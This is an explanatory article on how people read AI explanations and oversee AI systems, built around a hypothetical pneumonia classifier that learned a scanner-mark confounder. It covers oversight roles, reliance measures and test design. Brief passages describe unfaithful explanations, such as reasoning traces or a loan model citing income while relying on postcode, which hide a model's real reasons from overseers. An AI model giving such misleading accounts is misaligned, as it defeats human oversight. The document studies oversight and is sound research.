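# The human reader's role in AI explanations: recipient, participant or one of several overseers

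## Who reads an explanation and what the design lets them do

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the idea to 1958, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed programs that would reason in a formal language, so that people could follow their behaviour and adapt it. Most current models do not reason in a formal language. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples and stores it as a very large set of numbers, and even its developers usually cannot tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have therefore developed many methods that generate an explanation after the model has produced its output.

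*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines an explanation as the information a system provides about the cause of an output and the reason for it, and an interpretation as the understanding someone gains from that explanation. Two people can interpret the same explanation differently, so it matters who reads it. The reader is the person who interprets a model's output and its explanation.

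### The example: a chest X-ray classifier

A hypothetical hospital runs a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, on its chest X-rays. For each image, the classifier gives a probability of pneumonia and a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to that probability. The hospital uses a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to move, and this scanner stamps a small mark in the corner of every image. Very ill patients have pneumonia more often than others, so the mark and the disease often appeared together in the training data, and the classifier learned to rely partly on the mark. The mark is a confounder, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it.

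Four people read what the classifier produces. A radiologist reports on each patient, a senior radiologist audits a sample of finished reports, a safety officer monitors the figures for the whole hospital, and a developer at the vendor maintains the model. This case is invented, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of work for software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans.

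### Recipient, participant, one of several overseers

A recipient can inspect an explanation but cannot question or change it. If the hospital chooses this design, the radiologist sees only the score and the heat map. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, object that read-only explanations leave disagreements unresolved, because a user who can see that the model's reason is bad cannot correct it. The radiologist can still reject the score and write her own finding, but she cannot change the score that the next patient will get.

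A participant can act on the explanation or the model through a query or a correction. A query is a request for further information and leaves the model unchanged. A correction is feedback on a prediction or its reasons that is meant to change the model. Schwalbe and Finzel count both as interactivity, which they define as a person being able either to explore a model's workings step by step or to adapt the system. They mention adapting it by relabelling the data or by constraining how the model learns.

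For a designer, letting readers ask questions is very different from letting them make corrections. A radiologist who asks a bad question wastes a minute, but one who makes a bad correction may change the results of patients she will never see. People's corrections do not always improve accuracy. In a preliminary study, Chen and colleagues asked 14 people at a university to write rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease, and supplied guideline rules for comparison. Most participants preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, although the guideline rules were more accurate.

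In the design with several overseers, the hospital divides the work of checking among them. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity, aimed at reducing risk, in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law require it. Such an arrangement, called an oversight loop, can include people who act at different speeds, from a radiologist with one image to a regulator with a year of incident reports. Each overseer is also either a recipient or a participant, so the hospital must still decide whether each one may query or correct.

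### Kinds of explanation

The heat map is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. One common method, LIME, makes many copies of the input with different parts hidden and records the model's score for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, and the weight of each part becomes its attribution. The result is a coloured overlay for an image, while for a loan application it would be a list of factors such as income and age, each with its weight.

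These attributions are local, which means they concern one prediction, while a global explanation describes the whole model. Chen and colleagues produce a global explanation by training a decision tree, a branching set of if-then rules, to imitate a neural network. A local heat map can show that the scanner mark mattered for one patient, but a global rule could show that the mark raises the score for everyone, provided the tree imitates the network well and its vocabulary includes the mark.

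A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have altered the output, for instance "without the mark, the score would have fallen below the threshold for pneumonia". Researchers also use counterfactuals to test whether people have understood a model. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), an experiment on mushroom and wine classification, participants moved sliders and were told to "select one attribute and change it as little as possible" so that the AI's output would change. They worked from the explanation alone, without seeing how the AI responded to their edits.

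A what-if tool lets the reader query the model by editing the input, running the model again and seeing the new output. Tomsett and colleagues expect auditors to want repeated what-if tests to find out how sensitive a decision was to each fact. They add that an auditor investigating an old decision needs the system to respond as it would have at the time, which can take a lot of resources if the model has been updating itself since.

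Language models add the reasoning trace, which is text the model produces before its answer. A trace is easy to read because it is ordinary prose, but its fluency is not evidence that it completely or accurately describes how the model reached the answer. The X-ray classifier produces no trace, but an AI agent that books travel or edits files may produce pages of it for a person to approve.

### Trust and reliance

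Trust is the reader's attitude to the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. They measure reliance, which is behaviour, by recording whether the reader follows the system's output. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of the field, user studies typically measure task performance, whether people know when to trust the model, or what people report about their own understanding and trust. People can report high understanding and trust without performing the task well or knowing when to trust the model.

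A radiologist who thinks poorly of a classifier may still accept its results at three in the morning with forty images in the queue. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the pressures that undermine oversight. Her colleague may think highly of the classifier and still read every image before looking at the score. If a questionnaire about their opinions of the classifier were used to measure how much they rely on it, the colleague would wrongly score higher.

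Explanations can also lead to overreliance, which means following incorrect outputs. The 2025 survey reports that rule-based and example-based explanations often made people more likely to follow the AI's predictions, even when those predictions were wrong. Gaube and colleagues likewise conclude that explainability guarantees neither real understanding nor reliable intervention. But lower reliance is not always better. A radiologist who rejected every result would catch all the classifier's errors but lose all its correct answers, so a count of caught errors means little without a count of correct results wrongly rejected.

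### In the loop and on the loop

People use "human in the loop" for very different arrangements. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) give the examples of an annotator who labels the training examples that a model is least sure about and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose to distinguish such arrangements by asking what the person's contribution causes.

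A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective result without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces results by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Software that waits for someone's approval before acting has a gate, while software that acts unless someone vetoes the action within a short time has a switch. Their screens might look almost identical, but if the person doesn't respond, the first system stops and the second carries on. A mandatory signature counts as a gate even if people sign it routinely.

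Whether the radiologist is in the loop or on the loop depends on the process. She is in the loop for X-ray reports if none leaves the department until she signs it. Suppose the classifier also reorders her queue to put suspected pneumonia first, and she can drag an image back up the list. She is then on the loop for the queue, and a patient with a wrongly low score will wait unless she notices.

Baum and Laux also distinguish roles by timing. A person's role is synchronous if they can intervene before a particular result takes effect, and asynchronous if they review results later and can only influence future ones. The senior radiologist who audits last week's reports has an asynchronous role. A person has an anticipatory role if they set limits before the system runs, such as barring the classifier from images of children, and revise those limits based on how the system behaves.

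Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. A person can be in the loop without being an overseer. For example, someone who clicks "approve" on everything is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. A radiologist who signs reports and is also supposed to watch for faults in the classifier has both roles, and the routine of signing reports can weaken the critical distance that oversight needs. Baum and Laux's argument is conceptual, and they chose not to review how other authors use the terms, so readers of older studies would need to check which arrangement "in the loop" refers to.

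### Listing the readers

The first step in designing an explanation, or in judging one that already exists, is to list the people who will read it. Tomsett and colleagues offer six roles to work through. In the hospital they come out roughly as follows:

- Creators own or build the system and want to understand it well enough to improve it. These are the vendor and its developer.
- Operators supply inputs and receive outputs. The radiologist is one, and she needs to know whether the image she submitted is one that the classifier can handle.
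- Executors make decisions that the output informs. The radiologist is one of these as well, and so is the doctor who prescribes the antibiotics.
- Decision-subjects live with the decision. The patient may want to know the reason for it, or to challenge it.
- Data-subjects are the earlier patients whose X-rays went into the training data, many of whom may not know it.
- Examiners audit or investigate. The safety officer belongs here, as does the senior radiologist during an audit.

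The list helps designers notice people they have forgotten and conflicts between them. For example, a lender may not want loan applicants to understand a credit model well enough to game it. The list is less useful for assigning each person a single role, and Tomsett and colleagues allow one person to hold several. They could not agree on who the executor is when software advises a doctor, because the doctor chooses which treatment to offer but the patient decides whether to have it.

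Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, make the more basic objection that role lists mix up what people know with what they need. For example, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, divide the people around a model into builders, breakers and consumers. A doctor and a patient could both count as consumers, though they need very different explanations. An auditor may want the same feature-by-feature detail as a developer but lack the developer's training.

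Suresh and colleagues therefore describe readers' knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. Needs range from long-term goals, such as understanding a model, through objectives, such as improving it or contesting a decision, to immediate tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. A radiologist who must act on a prediction and a patient's lawyer who wants to contest it both need to judge whether it is reliable.

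The hospital case shows why this objection matters in practice. The radiographer who pushes the portable machine from bed to bed is the person most likely to know why the scanner mark is associated with pneumonia. She knows firsthand where the data comes from but may know nothing about machine learning. The label "operator" only partly fits her because she supplies the images but never sees the scores, so a designer who works from job titles would probably leave her out.

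Suresh and colleagues tried their vocabulary on 58 papers and found that it could describe the people and needs in all of them. This supports using the vocabulary to describe readers, but it does not establish that designers who use it build better explanations. A sensible procedure is to use the six roles to find the readers, then ask what each one knows and is trying to do.

### Three questions for each reader

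Readers differ in whether they can check a system's answer independently. Baum and Laux suggest a test for a closely related point, which is whether the person could, in principle, reach the same judgement without the system. A radiologist can, because the lungs are visible in the image. A clinician who has learned to recognise danger from years of a system's alerts may no longer be able to, and may then share the system's blind spots even when overriding it.

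Gaube and colleagues warn that poor designs create an illusion of control, in which people carry responsibility for harm they cannot prevent. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, observed a mild version of this problem. For three months they followed eight university tutors who reviewed logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week, but the lecturer wanted to check its quality first, and it went into the model only once. The tutors were unsure whether their work mattered, and they remained unsure after the interface was redesigned. Eight people on one course are a small sample, but they clearly had doubts because nobody could see what a correction did.

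Someone who checks the result after the reader may catch an error the reader missed, but the error may go unnoticed if each person assumes the other is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they documented the oversight of a hiring system with two designated overseers.

For the X-ray classifier, one plausible set of answers is:

| Reader | Can they check the answer? | What can they change? | Who acts next? |
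|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Yes, from the image, earlier images and the patient's history | The report on this patient | The treating doctor |
| Senior radiologist | Yes, by rereading the image, usually after treatment has begun | Which patients the department uses the classifier for | The safety officer and the vendor |
| Safety officer | Not for one image, but can compare error rates across scanners | Whether the hospital keeps the classifier switched on | The developer |
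| Developer | Only with confirmed diagnoses from the hospital | The model | The hospital, which tests and installs the new version |

### A heat map centred on the mark

Now suppose the classifier gives a patient a 0.91 probability of pneumonia, and the heat map is brightest over the mark in the corner.

The radiologist has learned that the reason is bad, but the answer may still be right, because patients on the portable scanner often do have pneumonia. If she dismissed every result with a heat map like this one, she would dismiss many correct ones. As a recipient, she should set the score aside, read the lungs herself and report the odd heat map to someone who can follow it up. As a participant with a what-if tool, she could cover the mark and run the classifier again. A fall from 0.91 to 0.40 would suggest that the mark accounted for much of the score, while a fall to 0.88 would suggest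 that the heat map overstated the mark's influence. If the design accepts corrections, she could flag the corner as irrelevant, and the developer could use that flag in retraining.

The senior radiologist can look for the opposite error, which can't be done from a single case. If the mark pushes scores up, its absence may leave them too low, and patients with pneumonia whose X-rays come from the fixed scanners may be falsely reassured. Their heat maps could look ordinary because the images contain no mark to highlight. An auditor who pulled only the cases with suspicious heat maps would miss these patients, so the radiologist also needs to sample unmarked images and reread them.

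A single heat map is of little use to the safety officer, who is not trained to read X-rays. Counts of the classifier's false alarms and missed cases on each scanner are more useful. If the false alarms cluster on the portable machine, the officer might restrict the classifier to images from the fixed scanners. That would stop those false alarms but would not reduce the missed cases, so the officer has good reason to talk to the senior radiologist first.

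The developer cannot tell whether this patient has pneumonia, but can find out whether the mark affects the score. To test this directly, the developer can paste the mark onto X-rays of healthy lungs and see whether their scores rise. If they do, the developer can crop the corners from the training images and retrain. Cropping may not be enough, because portable images also differ from the others in other ways, such as the patient's posture, and the new model could rely on one of those differences instead. The heat map would then look clean even though the model had much the same problem, so the hospital should compare the new version's error rates on each scanner before installing it.

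## Measuring trust, reliance and error detection

The hospital could learn how often the new classifier is wrong by comparing error rates on each scanner. But to learn whether the radiologist notices the errors, and whether the heat map helps her notice them, it has to test the classifier and its readers together. The conclusion can depend on which measure the hospital calculates.

### Trust scores, agreement and accuracy

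The easiest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 199 participants to rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI." The participants had just judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI's verdict to help them. About half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the verdict. Average trust was 4.45 without the highlights and 4.40 with them, but people who saw the highlights switched more often from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, a difference that the questionnaire alone would not have revealed.

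More recent work also shows a gap between attitude and behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire answers about reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. A questionnaire is still worth including because attitudes can help explain behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its correct advice and resisted less of its wrong advice. It also helps to ask a question with a right answer, such as how many of the classifier's next 100 results will be wrong. If the radiologist says two and the true figure is ten, the hospital can teach her that the classifier makes more errors than she expects.

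The rate of agreement is the share of an AI's outputs that the reader accepts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Eight reported the rate of agreement, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing the advice. Neither measure distinguishes accepting good advice from accepting bad advice. A radiologist who signs every result without reading it has an agreement rate of 100%, and so does one who studies every image on a day when the classifier makes no mistakes.

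Sixteen of the 22 studies measured the accuracy of the final decision. Accuracy depends on whether the advice was right, but it combines two mistakes, accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one, so a fall in one can hide a rise in the other.

### A thousand X-rays

Suppose the hospital tests the radiologist on two comparable sets of 1,000 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. She sees only the classifier's output for one set, and both the output and the heat map for the other. The classifier gets 100 X-rays wrong in each set. Every diagnosis is either pneumonia or no pneumonia, so she is right whenever she rejects a wrong output and wrong whenever she rejects a correct one.

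A reader's error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects, and her false override rate is the share of correct outputs that she rejects.

| | Classifier alone | Radiologist, output only | Radiologist, output and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 100 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 900 | 0 | 45 | 18 |
| Error detection rate | 0% | 40% | 30% |
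| False override rate | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Agreement with the classifier | 100% | 91.5% | 95.2% |
| Right final answers | 900 | 895 | 912 |

Judged by accuracy, the heat map succeeds, because the radiologist gets 17 more answers right with it and exceeds the classifier's own score of 900. But she also catches ten fewer errors, and her accuracy rises only because she leaves 27 more correct outputs unchanged. Without the heat map, she gets five fewer answers right than the hospital would by accepting every output unread, though that would leave all 100 errors uncaught.

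Which version is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. With these figures, the heat map is worth having unless accepting a wrong output does more than 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That ratio is too simple for a hospital, because a wrong output can be a false alarm or a missed pneumonia, and a radiologist who rejects a correct "pneumonia" output also misses a pneumonia. The hospital should calculate both rates separately for positive and negative outputs. Readers may also respond differently to the two kinds of output. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites studies of automated aids in which people's strategies depended on whether the aid mainly missed things or raised false alarms.

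A real experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), produced a milder version of this pattern. Explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied appropriately on AI advice by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented the advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice.

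### Sensitivity and criterion

A reader may catch fewer errors either because she has become worse at recognising them or because she has become less willing to reject outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating these two causes with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is noisy. Langer and colleagues distinguish a person's sensitivity, or how well they can detect errors in the output, from their response bias, or their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

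The theory assumes that every output gives the reader some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. The reader rejects whatever looks more suspicious than her threshold. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width, her two rejection rates are enough to work out how far apart the curves are and where her threshold lies:

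d' = z(error detection rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −[z(error detection rate) + z(false override rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 40% into −0.25 and 5% into −1.64. A sensitivity (d') of 0 means the reader rejects correct outputs as often as wrong ones. The criterion (c) is 0 when her threshold for rejecting an output lies midway between the two curves, and positive when she needs stronger evidence. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas and calls a positive c conservative.

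For the radiologist without the heat map:

d' = −0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.39

c = −(−0.253 − 1.645) / 2 = 0.95

With the heat map:

d' = −0.524 − (−2.054) = 1.53

c = −(−0.524 − 2.054) / 2 = 1.29

So she has become slightly better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, and much more reluctant to reject. The second change accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. If her criterion had moved but her sensitivity had stayed at 1.39, she would have rejected about 28 wrong outputs and 21 correct ones, giving about 907 right answers.

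If the small gain in sensitivity is real, the hospital could make better use of it. With her new sensitivity and her old criterion, she would reject about 43 wrong outputs and 39 correct ones. She would give only about 904 right answers, but she would catch more errors and overrule fewer correct outputs than she did without the heat map. The hospital could try to move her back towards her old criterion by telling her that missing an error is worse than overruling a correct output. According to *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, observers can adjust their criterion to the payoffs of different outcomes.

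Low sensitivity needs remedies other than telling the reader to reject more outputs. If her d' is near 0, that instruction would raise her rejection rates for correct and wrong outputs about equally. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, attribute failures to notice relevant cues to poor interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training.

Two groups can be about equally accurate but have different criteria for how much evidence they need before saying yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some got no help, and others got recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations declared a theme present on less evidence. Tests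 should therefore report the criterion as well as accuracy. The experiment does not show that recommendations made anyone a worse overseer, because a "hit" meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error.

The calculation raises three practical problems. The first is that z is infinite at 0% and 100%, which short tests often produce. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases. A reader who rejects none of 50 correct outputs then gets a false override rate of 0.5/51, or about 1%. The second is that combining readers' counts usually makes d' too low if some readers reject freely and others hardly ever, so the tester should calculate d' for each reader or use a statistical model that allows for differences between them. The third is that someone has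 to decide what counts as an error. A later diagnosis can settle that for pneumonia, but Langer and colleagues point out that detecting unfair outputs requires choosing a standard of fairness first.

### The reader's answer before the advice

When the radiologist accepts a wrong output from the classifier, she may have abandoned a correct diagnosis because of it, or she might have made the same mistake without it. The error detection rate is the same in both cases. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish the two by asking people for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards. They look only at cases where the first answer and the advice disagree, because when the two agree, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment.

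Their two measures are:

Relative AI reliance = cases where the reader switches from a wrong answer to correct advice / all cases where a reader who is initially wrong gets correct advice

Relative self-reliance = cases where the reader keeps a right answer against wrong advice / all cases where a reader who is initially right gets wrong advice

Suppose the radiologist, reading alone, is right on 60 of the 100 images that the classifier gets wrong and on 810 of the 900 that it gets right. Suppose too that she never changes an answer that matches the classifier's. When she sees the classifier's answers without the heat map, she keeps 40 of her 60 right answers, a relative self-reliance of 67%, and corrects 45 of her 90 mistakes, a relative AI reliance of 50%. With the heat map, she keeps 30 of the 60 (50%) and corrects 72 of the 90 (80%). The heat map has made her more willing to follow the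 classifier, whether it is right or wrong.

The same counts show whether her final answers are more accurate than the classifier's. They are if she keeps more right answers against wrong advice than wrong answers against correct advice. Without the heat map, she keeps 40 right answers and 45 wrong ones in this way, so the classifier would do better alone. With the heat map, she keeps 30 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so she does better than the classifier.

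Schemmer and colleagues go further and define appropriate reliance as a joint performance better than either the person or the AI achieves alone. The radiologist gets 870 diagnoses right by herself, the classifier gets 900, and together they get 912. With the heat map she would therefore meet this definition, even though she catches fewer of the classifier's errors than before. The target is reasonable if the hospital wants as many right diagnoses as possible, but it is not enough if her job is to catch the classifier's errors. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness could also be judged from an ethical perspective.

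In their own experiment, the highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly changed, at 72% without highlights and 69% with them. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an image classification experiment with 126 people, explanations shown alongside confidence scores instead made people better at resisting wrong advice and worse at accepting correct advice. Reporting only the measure that improved would make either intervention look better than it was.

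In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong. They mostly stuck to their first answer, so the fact that they usually rejected wrong advice is weak evidence that they recognised it as wrong.

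Researchers count overreliance differently, so two papers can report different amounts of it for the same behaviour. If the reader's initial answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are all wrong, the usual, older definition counts the case as overreliance, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis found each definition in ten studies.

Following a wrong output can also be a reasonable decision. If the image is ambiguous and the classifier is right nine times in ten, the radiologist should probably follow it, and sometimes she will be wrong. In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) accounted for this by considering people's prior beliefs and comparing their decisions with a benchmark of rational behaviour. They still found that models built to be understandable could lead to overreliance, and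 that the amount varied between models they considered equally understandable. The override rates in the 2026 experiment on wrong advice use no such benchmark, so they do not show on their own how many of the accepted errors a careful reader could have caught.

### Running a test

Organisations may prefer to test human oversight with a checklist rather than an experiment. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) discuss Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that the overseer has been trained. Only an experiment can show whether the overseer detects bad outputs, but experiments take expertise and money, and their results may not apply elsewhere. As one compromise, they suggest adding an experiment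 where the checklist leaves doubt.

For the X-ray classifier, an experiment could go as follows:

1. Collect past images with diagnoses that later tests confirmed, and run the classifier on all of them. Choose real errors from the results. An invented error with a borrowed heat map could be much easier or harder to spot than a real one.
2. Include errors that the confounder caused, both false alarms on marked images and missed pneumonias on unmarked ones.
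3. Include correct outputs with a bad reason, such as a real pneumonia where the heat map is brightest over the mark. Without them, a reader could do well by rejecting every odd heat map, which would fail in practice.
4. Assign images to the output alone or to the output with the heat map at random. Ideally each reader works with both versions but never sees the same image twice, so that differences between readers do not distort the comparison.
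5. Record a diagnosis before the advice where possible, and the final diagnosis in every case.
6. Calculate the classifier's own score on the same images, along with the readers' score before advice.
7. Report the two rejection rates, d' and c for each version, then repeat the calculation for the confounder errors alone.

The comparison with the output alone isolates the effect of the explanation. If the hospital compared the full system only with unaided radiologists, it could credit the heat map with a benefit that came entirely from the score. The comparison with the classifier alone shows whether the reader improves on the classifier's performance. The hospital runs these comparisons on past cases, since nobody should plant wrong results in the care of current patients.

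### How many errors to include

The number of errors in the test matters more than the number of images. In the 1,000-image example, detection drops from 40% to 30%, but each rate is based on only 100 errors. If the readings are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a drop of 23 percentage points to a rise of 3. The change in d', from 1.39 to 1.53, could also be due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the changes in the false override rate and the criterion, because the false override rate is based on 900 correct outputs and is much more precise.

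A common approximation gives the number of errors needed for each version:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates the tester wants to tell apart, and the factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 40% against 30%, n is about 353 errors for each version. At the classifier's natural error rate of one in ten, each version needs about 3,530 images. If only a fall from 40% to 20% would change the hospital's decision, 79 errors for each version are enough.

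The formula assumes independent readings, but judgements by the same reader tend to be correlated. A standard adjustment multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each reader sees and ρ is the correlation between one reader's judgements. If each reader sees 20 errors and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The hospital would then need about 690 readings of wrong outputs for each version, which would take 35 readers. Few departments have that many radiologists, which is a strong reason to have each reader use both versions or to run the test jointly with other hospitals.

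Confounder errors need their own calculation. A reader who catches none of ten has clearly done poorly, but the 95% interval for her true detection rate extends to about 31%. Ten cases are also too few to show that one explanation works better than another unless the difference is very large.

### What can distort the result

To get enough errors, experimenters often use far more than a real system would make. Schemmer and colleagues had a model with 86% accuracy, but they selected the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This can reverse a comparison. At the radiologist's two pairs of rates, the heat map gives more right answers when the classifier is wrong in 10% of cases. When it is wrong in 50% of cases, she would get 675 of 1,000 right without the heat map and only 640 with it. The order changes at an error rate of about 23%. A tester who has to use extra errors should therefore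 recalculate accuracy for the real error rate e:

accuracy = (1 − e) × (1 − false override rate) + e × error detection rate

That corrects the arithmetic, but the error rate may also affect the reader's behaviour. Someone who meets an error in every second case may become more suspicious than she would be on the ward, which would lower her criterion. Sensitivity should be more stable, at least in theory, and a tester can check this by telling readers different error rates and seeing whether only the criterion moves. *Represented but misread* (2026) used a similar check on language models judging whether texts were AI-written, telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% were. A hospital would be prudent to run at least one long session at the natural error rate as well.

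Long experiments may themselves increase overreliance. In 2023, Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, noted that earlier experiments had given participants between 20 and 50 tasks in a row, and suspected that people stopped trying. They asked 47 participants to work out the occupations of 50 people from short biographies, with an AI's suggestion above each one. Every block of five contained one wrong suggestion, so they could track how overreliance changed. Among participants who did all the tasks in one session, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while the time spent on each task fell.

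The researchers had hoped that people who did the blocks in ten short sessions would overrely less, but their overreliance was higher in one analysis and not significantly different in another. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short version may have been just as tiresome. The experiment is too small to show whether fatigue or growing trust in the AI caused the rise. Either way, an average over 50 tasks would hide the change. Spreading the errors evenly through a test and reporting early and late blocks separately takes little effort, and is especially useful when the AI's user is a radiologist who will face forty images in a night.

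Most of the evidence also comes from people who do not do the task for a living. Raees and Papangelis found lay participants or crowd workers in 20 of their 22 studies, and simulated AI in seven. Schemmer and colleagues' participants were right about 55% of the time before they saw any advice, which is close to guessing, so they had little knowledge to help them recognise the AI's errors. Radiologists should have more, but expertise may not protect them from every effect. Benk and Miller found that people with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in criterion. Their participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so a hospital should test its own radiologists before assuming that either result applies to them.

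The recorded first answer is harder to deal with, because researchers cannot calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance without it. Twenty of the 22 studies had people answer before seeing the advice in at least some of their experiments. Schemmer and colleagues warn that answering first changes the task, because people who have already worked on a case may rely less on wrong advice, or may become attached to their first answer and ignore correct advice. They suspect that this contributed to the low relative AI reliance in their own results. If the hospital's normal screen shows the score as soon as the image opens, a test that requires a diagnosis first could make the hospital's oversight look better than it is.

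One solution is to give some readers the normal screen and ask only for their final answer. That answer and the confirmed diagnosis are enough to calculate the error detection rate, false override rate, d' and c. A second group can also record a first answer, which supplies the two relative measures. The difference between the groups' detection rates then estimates how much the extra step changed behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues also suggest using cases that people solved without AI to build a model that predicts what a reader would have answered alone. This avoids interrupting the reader, but the prediction may be wrong for a difficult image.

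## Giving readers a one-way explanation

The hospital's simplest option is a one-way explanation, in which the radiologist receives the score and the heat map and can only read them. To catch the earlier example's error using the heat map, she has to notice the bright patch over the scanner mark. She also has to know what a valid reason for the score would look like, such as a cloudy area in the lung, and recognize that the patch isn't one. Then she has to set the score aside and read the image herself.

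She could fail at any of these four steps. If she had an independent 80% chance of completing each one, she would complete all four for only about 41% of the errors that the heat map could reveal. This limits what the heat map can add, but not her overall detection rate, because she might catch other errors just by looking at the lungs.

### Errors that leave no sign in the explanation

However careful the radiologist is, she can't detect an error from an explanation that shows no sign of it. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. If the classifier relied on the scanner mark but an unfaithful heat map was brightest over the lung, she would see a plausible medical reason for the score and accept it.

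In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a spurious cue to someone who does not already know what it is. They trained models that verifiably relied on artificial cues planted in the training data. Then they tried feature attributions, rankings of the most influential training examples, and a method that estimates how much a concept chosen by a person affects the output. All three were ineffective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially when the cue had no visible outline, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions could also indicate that a model relied on a planted cue when it did not.

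*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a way to compare all types of explainer on this problem and argues that some of them may detect unknown confounders. Even if an explainer scores well, a busy reader may still miss the cue. The scanner mark is a relatively easy case because it is small, visible and far from the lungs. If the portable scanner had instead made every image slightly blurrier, the heat map would have had no obvious area to highlight.

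*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan et al., 2025) points out that the supporting details in a chatbot's response are about why the answer is correct, and may have little to do with how the model produced it. A reader can still use such details to catch a wrong answer, for example by checking a mathematical derivation line by line, even if the model didn't reach its answer that way. But checking the details won't reveal a bad reason that the model used and left out. If a model turns down a loan applicant because of her postcode and then writes a paragraph about her income, a reader who checks the income figures will find nothing wrong and won't learn that the postcode mattered.

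### Noticing the flaw

Many readers miss visible flaws in explanations. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) paired 400 everyday moral scenarios, each consisting of an image and a short text, with a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some reasoning chains intact and altered others by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 crowd workers read one chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

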